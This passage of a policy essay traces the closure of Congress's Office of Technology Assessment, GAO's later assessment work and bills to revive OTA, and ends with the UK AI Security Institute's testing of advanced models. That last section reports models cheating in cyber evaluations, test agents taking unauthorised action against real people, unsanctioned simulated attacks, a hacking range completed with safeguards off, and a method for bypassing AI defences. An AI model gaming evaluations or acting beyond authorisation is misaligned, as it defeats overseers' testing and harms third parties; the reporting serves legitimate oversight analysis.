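The Harvard commentary criticises the Court's reasoning. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer to agencies on matters of discretion. NEPA calls for a "detailed" statement. The Court could have defined that word itself, but it left the level of detail mostly to the agencies and explained why in only a few sentences.

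The part of the ruling on separate projects matters most for technology assessment, which is meant to cover derivative effects too. An agency approving a motorway could now probably leave the suburbs that would grow along it out of its review, because other people would build them. In 2025 the White House environmental council also withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations. Agencies must still review their projects, but they have much more freedom to decide what a review involves.

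### What broad technology assessment lacks

The table compares the conditions that make these duties workable with the conditions of a broad assessment, such as TAB's study of a long power cut.

| | NICE appraisal | NEPA statement | Broad technology assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Should the NHS pay for this treatment for these patients? | How would this project and its alternatives affect the environment? | How might this technology affect society? |
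| **Agreed measure** | Cost per QALY | None | None |
| **Who must act** | NHS bodies | The agency making the decision | Often several ministries, companies and local authorities |
| **Enforcement** | A legal duty to fund, and patients' right to the treatment | Lawsuits | Usually none |

What a law can demand depends largely on whether the effects can be measured on a common scale. NICE can compare a cancer drug with an asthma treatment because it counts the benefits of both in QALYs, so the law can require the NHS to act on the result. There is no agreed way to add up lost wetlands, new jobs and greenhouse gases, so Congress could more easily require agencies to examine these effects than tell them what to decide. Most broad assessments have the same problem with effects on privacy, employment or trust in elections.

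There is also rarely one person who could comply with a broad assessment. The power-cut study, for example, would have required action from ministries, hospitals, electricity companies and local emergency services. Mayntz pointed out that governments influence technology mostly through incentives and subsidies. She thought a national office could do little more than supply information where local authorities make the important decisions.

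Parliaments are also harder to bind than hospitals or agencies. A majority can usually change or suspend parliament's procedures, and a court is unlikely to strike down a law because members did not read a report about it.

A legislature could instead attach a duty to particular decisions. For example, a ministry might have to reply in writing to any relevant assessment before it funded a research programme or licensed a new kind of power station. The minister could still reject the advice, but would have to give reasons that others could check. But officials would then have an incentive to define each decision narrowly, as in the railway case, so the assessment might miss the indirect effects.

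## Why were some offices closed while others survived?

OTA's founding law did not protect it. Congress left the 1972 Act in force and closed the office in 1995 by refusing to fund it. Denmark and Flanders gave up their public assessment bodies in 2012. People have blamed OTA's end on symbolic budget cutting, duplication, bias, late reports and too few members of Congress using it. Most of these complaints could also apply to offices that survived, and the 1995 votes were close enough that OTA might have survived too.

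### How Congress stopped paying for OTA

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress on a promise of smaller government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee responsible for that budget. On 21 June 1995 he presented a spending bill with no money for OTA. According to the Congressional Record (1995) for that day, the bill also closed the office that supplied constituents with flags flown over the Capitol, gave up a warehouse and a parking lot, and cut the General Accounting Office (GAO) by 15 per cent.

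Packard praised OTA's professionals but argued that Congress could have scientific questions studied by the Congressional Research Service, the GAO, the National Academy of Sciences or contractors. He also said that OTA had strayed into subjects beyond science and that some of its reports had come too late to be of value.

Two members tried to save the office. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed $18.6 million to keep it as it was. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed $15 million and about a quarter fewer staff, and would have moved the office into the Congressional Research Service. His plan took the money from other parts of the Library of Congress, the research service's parent. This let Packard tell members they were choosing between OTA and the Library, whose head had telephoned him twice to object. Fazio replied that the bill was $26 million below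 its spending limit, so Congress could restore the Library's money later.

| Date in 1995 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Should the House replace Fazio's plan with Houghton's? | Yes, 228–201 |
| 21 June | Should the House add Houghton's plan to the bill? | No, 213–214 (later cancelled) |
| 22 June | The same question again | Yes, 220–204 |
| 20 July | Should the Senate set aside a similar plan? | Yes, 54–45 |
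| 22 September | Should the Senate accept the final bill, which closed OTA? | Yes, 94–4 |

The one-vote defeat on 21 June caused an uproar. Democrats said the Republican leaders had ignored two Democratic members who were trying to vote, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), an article in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *FYI*. The Republican majority leader admitted that many in his party who had supported Houghton also felt cheated out of a victory. The leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again.

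The debate of 22 June, printed in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), shows that the House adopted Fazio's amendment, as changed by Houghton, by 220 votes to 204. About thirty Republicans voted for it, although Packard had told them that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it. The Congressional Research Service's history of OTA says in one place that the House adopted such an amendment and in another that the amendment did not pass. The cancelled vote may explain the confusion.

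The Senate was less sympathetic. Its Republicans had already publicly supported abolishing OTA, and one of their leaders, Connie Mack of Florida, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the Senate's version of the bill. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, proposed giving OTA $15 million. He would fund this with small percentage cuts to the GAO, the printing office and the upkeep of the Capitol, without cutting the Library's budget.

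Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who had chaired the same subcommittee for six years, opposed him. In the Congressional Record (1995) for 20 July, Reid called OTA a luxury and said that it had produced 50 major reports in the previous year, while the research service had produced 11,000. These totals mean little, because Reid counted a long OTA study the same as any short paper. His claim that senators' staff depended on the research service but not on OTA was more damaging.

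Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, thought OTA deserved to survive on its own merits, but the Library and the GAO had built up similar abilities and he wanted to make cuts. Mack complained that a planned small group of experts had grown to 203 people, while the president's science adviser managed with 39. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, replied that the GAO could not take over the work. Only 4 per cent of the GAO's staff had doctorates, against 58 per cent at OTA, and the GAO had relied on OTA for the technical parts of its own studies.

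Mack won a motion to set Hollings's amendment aside. The vote did not closely follow party lines, with ten Democrats voting with Mack and ten Republicans with Hollings (Congressional Record, 1995). Mack would have lost if five of those Democrats had changed sides.

The two chambers had passed different bills, so a conference committee had to agree on one text. This put OTA at a disadvantage that the House vote did not show, because the conferees came mainly from the subcommittees that had tried to close it. AIP's newsletter FYI calculated from the floor votes that all but one of the likely Republican conferees opposed keeping OTA (*Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*, 1995). Packard, who would represent the House, had already promised to fight to shut it down.

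The conferees agreed on 27 July to close the office, Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. They allowed $6.1 million for an orderly shutdown, according to the Congressional Record (1995) for 6 September. Members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, and few would reject Congress's entire budget over one small office. The Senate's vote of 94 to 4, recorded in Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 461*, is therefore almost no evidence of how senators felt about OTA.

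Houghton (1995) thanked OTA's staff in *In Memoriam* the day before the office closed on 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the bill in October for reasons unrelated to OTA, and the House had to take up the text again at the end of that month, but by then the office was no longer operating.

### Denmark and Flanders

In late 2011, while preparing the 2012 budget, the Danish government dropped the Danish Board of Technology's grant, even though the board's consensus conferences had won admirers abroad. The board carried on as a foundation.

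The board blamed the division between left and right for weakening demand for its advice. This may explain why few politicians defended the board, but it does not explain why the government acted in 2011, because the board itself said the division had already lasted for years.

The Flemish parliament gave up its institute in 2012, and the regional government moved the research to an existing technology institute. Packard had proposed roughly the same arrangement for OTA, with another body doing the work instead of a separate office. Members presumably had no strong objection to the research itself. They may have wanted to save money, thought a separate institute unnecessary, or had little use for its reports, and the transfer fits all of these motives. After the move, the researchers answered to the government instead of parliament, so they had less reason to write for opposition members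 who wanted to question a minister.

The comparison by van Est and colleagues suggests another similarity between the two bodies. Both gave science and society, but not the government, a share of control. The Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices also involved the government, and they have lasted. Perhaps a body that divides its attention between parliament and the public needs a ministry as an ally when money is short. But two cases are little basis for a rule, and this one does not fit OTA, which worked for Congress alone.

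### Was it about the money?

Packard said his bill was important "in a symbolic sense". It covered about 0.12 per cent of the federal budget, and he wanted to show voters that Congress would cut its own spending first. OTA's budget of about $22 million was roughly $15 of every $1 million the government spent. Closing the office had its own costs, so it saved only about $9 million more in the first year than Houghton's plan would have.

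Hollings thought his colleagues wanted something to boast about in their campaigns, and abolishing an agency gave them more to boast about than shrinking one. Many Democrats also liked the idea of setting an example. Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat who voted to keep OTA, told his constituents that Congress had to lead on fiscal discipline (Hamilton (1995), in *Congressional Reform*).

This is a good explanation of why Congress was looking for something to cut in 1995, but not of why it chose OTA, because the other support agencies faced the same leaders that year. By Mack's figures, the GAO lost about $68 million, three times OTA's whole budget, but it still received $374 million in the final bill, according to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*. The House bill gave the Congressional Research Service the same amount as the year before.

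The Senate even proposed $2.6 million more for the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. Republicans had just passed a law to limit the costs that Congress imposes on states and cities, and it would not work without the budget office's estimates. The new majority was willing to pay for analysis that its own laws required, but none of those laws required a report from OTA.

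### Was OTA duplicating other agencies?

Duplication was the critics' main public argument against OTA, but opponents had already used it in 1972, and Congress created OTA anyway and funded it for more than twenty years. Duplication therefore cannot by itself explain why Congress changed its mind in 1995, unless the overlap had grown. Bennett said that it had, but judging by Grassley's figures, the GAO still seems to have been far from able to replace OTA.

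Other offices have survived despite overlapping with one another. Britain's POST works alongside the House of Commons Library, which also writes briefings for members. By Packard's own account, the GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do much the same scientific work, and both survived. According to Vote Smart, the final bill also told the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after the buildings, to propose how other congressional agencies could take over OTA's functions, which suggests that they were not already doing the same work.

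The argument may still have won votes, because members who knew little about OTA could more comfortably support closing it if they believed someone else would answer the same questions.

### Were its reports too late, or biased?

Lateness is the weakest explanation for the closures. Packard gave it only one sentence. Germany's TAB produced mainly long studies for three decades before it began offering short ones in 2023, and the Bundestag kept renewing its contract. So an office can last without being fast, though POST, with its short briefings, fits the idea that speed helps. Late reports probably lost OTA some supporters, including Robert Walker, who complained about them later and voted against the office in 1995.

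Bias is harder to rule out as a reason for closing OTA, but the Senate debate offers some evidence against it. Hollings said that nobody in the debate had criticised the quality of OTA's work. Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington state, said members of both parties had jointly requested 79 per cent of its reports since 1980. Orrin Hatch, who had fiercely attacked the office in the 1970s, now co-sponsored the amendment to save it, while Reid, a Democrat, argued for closing it. If most Republicans had thought OTA was working for the Democrats, the vote would probably have been more partisan.

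But members who disliked OTA's politics had good reason to cite duplication instead, because that argument was more polite and could win over Democrats. Jesse Helms, a critic of OTA's missile-defence work, voted to close it. Most members did not have to share his view, because a few determined leaders were enough to close the office once the bill reached the conference committee. Bimber's argument about neutrality therefore fits the House vote, which OTA won, better than it fits the conference.

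### Did too few members use it?

Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argued in October 2026 that OTA closed for lack of demand. Using the three qualities described by Cash and colleagues, she wrote that the office had earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. In her view, most members of Congress had too little reason to miss it.

The 1995 debates partly support this. Many of OTA's most active defenders served on its board, including Representatives Houghton, Michael Oxley and George Brown, and Senators Grassley, Claiborne Pell and Ted Stevens of Alaska, who had chaired it. Oxley, a Republican from Ohio, said he was fairly new to OTA and described how it had helped him with a dispute between the FBI and telephone companies over the cost of wiretaps. His experience suggests that contact with the office could win people over, but OTA's rules limited most members'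 contact with it.

The argument over the Superconducting Super Collider supports the same conclusion. Congress had abandoned this giant particle accelerator in Texas after spending billions of dollars. Packard said OTA had refused to study it, and Reid and Mack also faulted the office for not producing a report. Hollings answered that OTA could act only when a committee asked, and that the chairmen concerned already favoured the project and did not want a study. If Hollings was right, OTA was blamed for not doing a study that powerful members had chosen not to request. Mayntz had predicted this kind of blocking for offices that serve parliaments.

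The German and British offices have a wider base of users in parliament. Every party group on the Bundestag's research committee can propose studies, and many members of the House of Commons have signed up for POST's briefings. But in Denmark, requests for hearings had fallen before the board lost its grant.

Even so, Goldman's "never" is too strong. There was demand for OTA's work, though it was concentrated in a few committees. Whiteman's interviews showed that congressional staff used it, and Reid's own figure of 50 major reports in a year suggests that the office had work to do. In the House, 220 members voted to keep the office, including many who could not have used it much.

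An office can also survive when only a small group uses it. STOA, the European Parliament's office, is still open, although its own panel wanted it better promoted among other members. This may be because it never faced a new majority that was looking for an agency to abolish.

A combination of two of these causes most likely explains OTA's closure. Republican leaders wanted a visible cut, and losing OTA would inconvenience fewer members than losing any other support agency. The claim that other agencies could do its work then made the choice easier to defend. This explanation fits the treatment of the GAO and the Congressional Budget Office better than any single cause does, but it still relies on guesses about motives.

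### How much can a few cases prove?

Three closures are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially since the surviving offices differ from OTA in many ways. OTA needed new funding every year, whereas TAB has a five-year contract, so the Bundestag's leaders have fewer occasions to drop it. POST costs so little that closing it would hardly impress voters as a saving. Either difference could matter as much as demand. But being small is not enough to protect an office, since the Danish and Flemish bodies were much smaller than OTA and were also closed.

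It is also easy to blame a closure on lack of demand after the fact. To test Goldman's explanation, researchers would have to count how many members asked for or read each office's work in the years before anyone threatened it, and then see which offices lasted. They would also have to consider whether a third factor affected both demand and survival. In Denmark, for example, divided politics may have both reduced requests and made the board easier to cut.

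Closure led to different outcomes. The Danish board still exists but no longer has its public role, the Flemish research continued elsewhere, and OTA's staff dispersed.

Chance may also have played a part. If five senators had voted differently on 20 July, both chambers would have entered the conference with $15 million for OTA, and Packard and Mack would have found it much harder to remove. People comparing these offices could then have explained OTA's survival by its bipartisan board, expert staff and majority in the House.

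## What has Congress used since 1995, and would a new office do better?

Since OTA closed, Congress has turned mainly to its auditors at GAO (renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) for technology assessment. GAO now has a science team about as large as OTA was, and it answers some questions within a day. In October 2026, four Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to create a separate office as well. The bill would address several of the old complaints about OTA, but it specifies no funding, and GAO's growth has made it harder than it was in 1995 to rebut the objection that a separate office would duplicate existing work.

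### How GAO took up the work

GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 with a pilot study of biometrics, the use of fingerprints, faces and other physical features to identify people. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had published only 16 by 2019, or about one a year.

In January 2019 GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, and announced plans to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. The team had 129 people by July 2022, according to GAO (2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), a progress report to Congress, projected 175 staff for 2025, more than the 143 that Congress had usually allowed OTA. About a quarter of GAO's team had doctorates.

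Not all of these people work on assessments. Between 2019 and early 2025 the team published 32 technology assessments and 67 audits of federal science programmes. It also wrote 53 two-page briefings, which typically take three months each.

GAO often starts an assessment on its own initiative, so it is ready when several committees become interested. OTA usually waited for a committee to ask, which exposed it to criticism over the Superconducting Super Collider.

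GAO's budget limits this freedom. GAO asked for $933.9 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, but Congress gave it $811.9 million, the same as the year before. In April 2026 GAO's acting head asked for $860 million in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026). Even that would pay for about 10 per cent fewer staff than GAO had at the end of fiscal 2024. Brown gave no separate figure for the science team, which may now be smaller than 175. Requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources and have priority, so the assessments GAO starts itself are probably among the easiest to cut.

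### What GAO has told Congress about AI

Brown lists 44 GAO technology assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones. Eight are about AI. Three of these cover generative AI in general, including one from 2025 on its environmental and human effects. The others cover particular uses, such as drug development and medical diagnosis.

Like OTA, GAO usually offers policy options in these reports. Its assessment of AI for forecasting storms, floods and wildfires offered five, including filling the data gaps that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. Nobody in particular has to respond to these options, so it is hard to find out later whether anyone adopted them.

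GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, is more urgent. GAO found that AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that AI agents can carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, someone had AI agents test malicious software against different security products. GAO took both cases from industry reports, which helped it include an incident only five months old but made it dependent on what companies chose to disclose.

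GAO's audits are easier to follow up because they tell a named agency what to do. In 2024 a Senate committee asked for a review of how the Defense Department makes sure its AI is safe and trustworthy. The resulting report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), found that the department's chief AI office had trouble with staffing and coordination, and recommended that the office fix both. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that the department had not yet carried them all out.

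Across the science team's audits from 2019 to early 2025, agencies agreed with 194 of 210 recommendations and had carried out 94. Some of the rest were probably still in progress. OTA and the European offices have not been able to show as clearly how their work was used. However, these figures cover agencies rather than legislators, and audits address narrower questions than assessments do.

### Does Congress use GAO's assessments?

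Congress uses GAO. Brown reported that GAO officials testified 46 times in fiscal 2025, and that members and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings. The spending bills for 2026 contained over 30 provisions based on its findings.

These figures cover everything GAO does, and much of its work is about waste and cost. The laws Brown gave as examples include new limits on how states finance Medicaid and a measure to stop payments to dead people. None of them is about AI, and Brown did not credit any to a technology assessment.

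GAO's advice on draft bills provides better evidence. In 2023 and 2024, its experts commented on 17 drafts for eight committees and the staff of five members. GAO describes this as help with AI legislation, though the topics also included preparing for infectious diseases. It advised one committee's staff for six months before the committee voted on several AI bills, sometimes replying within 24 hours.

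GAO does not report whether its comments changed the bills or whether any of the bills passed. But its advice reached the people drafting the bills while they could still change them, which OTA's full reports often failed to do. This also suggests that committees want quick help from a trusted source more than they want another long report.

### The 2019 study and the proposals based on it

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate body for science advice, and whether one would duplicate existing services. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit organisation that advises on how government works, published the results in October 2019. It found gaps in four of the six kinds of support it examined: short and medium-length reports, informal consultation, contact with outside experts, and horizon scanning.

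NAPA recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser to connect members with the right experts. NAPA said it had not evaluated bringing OTA back, because Congress had been building up GAO's assessment work since 2002. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a new OTA would do better. In 2025 GAO, judging its own work, wrote that it had substantially closed the four gaps.

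Congress has not created the adviser's office. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had set up for a different purpose, was seeking sponsors for its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that would create the office. Under the bill, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser. When one party controls both chambers, the minority party would have no formal say.

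NSCEB was also looking for sponsors for its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), which would write GAO's science team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. GAO spends an average of about $221,000 a year per employee, so this would pay for about 60 people, roughly a third of the team projected for 2025. The money would help only if GAO kept spending its own funds on the rest of the team.

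### Attempts to bring OTA back

Because Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, it could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. In 2019 the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for this, but the final law for fiscal 2020 included no money for it. That $6 million would pay for about 27 people at GAO's current average cost.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has repeatedly proposed reforming the office and renaming it the Congressional Office of Technology. His first bill had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). His second had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and also died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022). He introduced another in 2023. Senator Thom Tillis,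 a North Carolina Republican, helped introduce an identical bill in the Senate, according to CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet that favours revival. Neither 2023 bill became law.

On 29 October 2026, Takano introduced the latest version, H.R. 10946, with three other Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Four days later, Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that Congress had about two months left to pass it. The bill had not yet advanced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

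### A new office, or more support for GAO?

The sponsors argue that members of Congress vote on subjects they do not understand. Sean Casten, a Democratic sponsor, said he could evaluate energy technologies but lacked the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population (Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026)).

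Supporters of a new office also worry about self-interested advice to Congress. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), lobbyists for AI companies have been circulating draft bills in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Senator Edward Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963.

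An independent assessor could tell members whether anyone could show, before a company released the model, that such a harm was imminent. But GAO could study this too, so the example is a better argument for independent advice than for a new office.

The case for a separate office depends on what GAO cannot easily do. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* points out that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service has to cover every subject before Congress. GAO already offers both quick answers and long assessments, so a new office would differ from it less than this suggests. But an office that did only technology assessments would not have to put them aside when Congress ordered more audits.

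Independence from the president is a stronger argument for a new office. The president appoints the head of GAO, with the Senate's approval, and in April 2026 the agency had only an acting head. In 1972 Jack Brooks wanted legislators to control OTA for much the same reason. GAO has often criticised presidents' programmes, so the risk of presidential influence may be small, but a board with equal numbers from each party would reduce it.

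Those who would rather build on GAO can point to its existing staff and procedures. *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (Washington Monthly, 2023) praised GAO's science team as a sign that Congress was rebuilding its own expertise. A new office would need time to earn the same standing. By the Federation of American Scientists' own account, OTA took most of a decade to become credible and be seen as fair. At that pace, an office that opened in 2027 would not be fully trusted until the mid-2030s, after Congress had made many of its decisions about AI.

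Politicians who want to show they have abolished something are also less tempted to target a team inside a large agency than a separate office. But GAO's managers can shrink the team without a vote in Congress, and few people outside GAO would notice. They do not seem to want to do this at present. GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes hiring AI experts, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026).

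### Which complaints would the bill answer?

The new bill shares its main ideas with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), Takano's previous attempt. The table compares both bills with the complaints about OTA.

| Complaint about OTA | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Reports came too late | The 2026 bill sets a two-week limit for answering questions. The 2023 bill let staff give quick advice without the board's review. |
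| Ordinary members had little access | The 2023 bill let any member request an assessment. |
| The office favoured one party | The 2023 bill called for equal numbers of assessments for each party, as far as practicable. |
| It duplicated other agencies | Both bills tell the office to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. |

The two-week limit would help members facing a vote, but it could crowd out longer studies. If each of the 535 voting members asked one question a year, the office would have to answer about ten a week, which might leave few of its 27 staff for other work. Being popular with members would solve OTA's problem with demand, but the office would then be short of staff unless Congress was willing to spend more than $6 million on it.

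The rule on party balance would make it harder for one senator to dominate the programme, as critics accused Edward Kennedy of doing. Applied strictly, it would also let the less interested party limit the work. If Democrats asked for 30 studies and Republicans for five, the office could do only ten. The rule would not address bias in the studies themselves. The new bill would also let scientists and engineers join for up to a year while on leave from universities or industry, which could make that bias harder to manage. They would know more about current AI models than most permanent staff, but someone on leave from an AI company could not easily write about AI regulation without raising the kind of suspicion that Ashton Carter's links raised in 1984.

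Coordination with GAO is a weak answer to the charge that a new office would duplicate GAO's work. In 1995 OTA's defenders could argue that GAO lacked the scientists to do technology assessment, but GAO now has them and has just published an assessment of AI and cybersecurity. A new office would have to choose subjects that GAO is unlikely to cover, or offer members something GAO does not, such as a role in governing the office.

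The 2023 bill also required the board to tell the appropriations subcommittees each year how many requests it had received and what the office had done about them. OTA's defenders could have used such a record in 1995, though it would help the new office's opponents just as much if the requests did not come.

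## Who assesses advanced AI for governments, and do governments act on it?

Governments now get much of their technical advice on advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them) from bodies inside the executive branch. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before companies release them and publishes many of the results. Ministers quote its findings to Parliament, and after one of the institute's tests, the national cyber agency told organisations to reassess their risks. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and the institute cannot stop a release. The American equivalent has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing its research. Two international panels review existing science, and in 2026 the US government refused to back either.

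| Body | Client | Access to AI models | Main output | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers and allied governments | Unreleased models, by agreement with companies | Test results and research | The Cabinet Office |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | The administration, with industry as a partner | Unreleased models, by agreement with companies | Tests and voluntary standards | The Commerce Department, increasingly with the White House |
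| International AI Safety Report | Governments in general | None of its own | A regular review of published research | An independent chair and about 100 experts |
| UN scientific panel on AI | All UN members | None of its own | A yearly summary of the evidence | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Parliamentary offices | Members of parliament | Usually only released models | Briefings and longer studies | Parliaments, or institutes working for them |

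### The British institute

Britain created its institute after hosting an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that national security tests needed sensitive knowledge that only governments had.

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about 130 times the direct running costs that Britain's parliamentary office, POST, reported in 2017. Leading companies let the institute test their models before release and give it some insight into how they develop them.

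Most of the AI Security Institute's work is experimental. Staff give a model a task, such as attacking a simulated network or rebuilding a biological research tool from a published paper, and measure how far it gets. They also try to defeat the safeguards that companies build into their models. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so staff have to check how a model succeeded as well as how often.

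Unlike OTA, the British institute can run its own experiments, but these can also do harm. In a routine cyber test in 2026, its AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute stopped the activity, investigated and published its findings.

The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. These links help its findings reach the top of government quickly. Few people without experience at an AI company could do the institute's work. But it needs goodwill from companies to see their models and from ministers to survive, so it has reasons to be careful with both. It has still published awkward results, including a finding in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned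 attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's best-known result comes from a cyber range, a simulated network where a model must plan an attack, link many steps and recover when something fails. In earlier ranges, staff had planted a weak route for models to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route.

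Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

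| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to the institute, the two Astra models went beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute said it had not seen this behavior in its ranges before.

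The institute also stated the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes in detail. Several made the attack easier than a real one. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded.

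Other conditions could have made the task harder, such as the models' lack of internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a model might do better with other instructions or more computing time.

The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. They are still relevant to misuse because safeguards can fail. In February 2026 the institute had published an automated method for bypassing the defences of the best-protected AI systems.

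Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model's success rate on this network is high. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would succeed in all twelve only about 7 per cent of the time. But more runs on the same network would not show how the model would do against a bank or a hospital. In the next version, the institute plans to start some runs from outside the network and others from a foothold inside it, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

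### What followed the test

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. The test was much faster than any OTA study, but only because the institute had spent five months preparing the range. OpenAI could have used the results before it launched the model, around the time it published its own safety document on 17 November. The institute published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

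OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI may have planned these measures regardless of the institute's assessment. Under its own rules, OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level. By the time the institute reported, OpenAI had itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and the institute said its results supported that rating.

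The NCSC responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that the progress of AI models had changed their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

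This is a well-documented case of instrumental use, because the agency named the test and gave specific advice in response. But the NCSC had helped with the range, so it was hardly a sceptic who needed persuading. The advice is also the easiest kind for a government to give, because companies and hospitals have to do the work and ministers do not have to confront an AI developer.

A harder case would arise if the institute thought a model too dangerous to release and the company disagreed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published the day after OpenAI's safety document, addresses this possibility. The MPs praised the institute's "invaluable work" but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model, hear about incidents, or get any action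 when it disagrees with the company.

The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models or to restrict or halt their deployment. It also said that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that no such thresholds existed. So even if ministers could stop a release and had results from a test like Zero Energy, they would have no agreed level of cyber capability at which to act.

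### How ministers use the institute's findings

Ministers do cite the institute when they announce policy. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The statement then described recent incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including the institute's own. It went on to list government measures, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents.

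In the statement, the minister cites the institute's finding and presents the spending as a response to these dangers, but this does not show that the finding caused the spending. The money came from a wider defence investment plan, and ministers might have approved both programmes because of advice from the intelligence agencies or news reports. An earlier draft of the plan, or minutes showing who proposed the programmes and why, would help to establish whether the finding influenced the decision.

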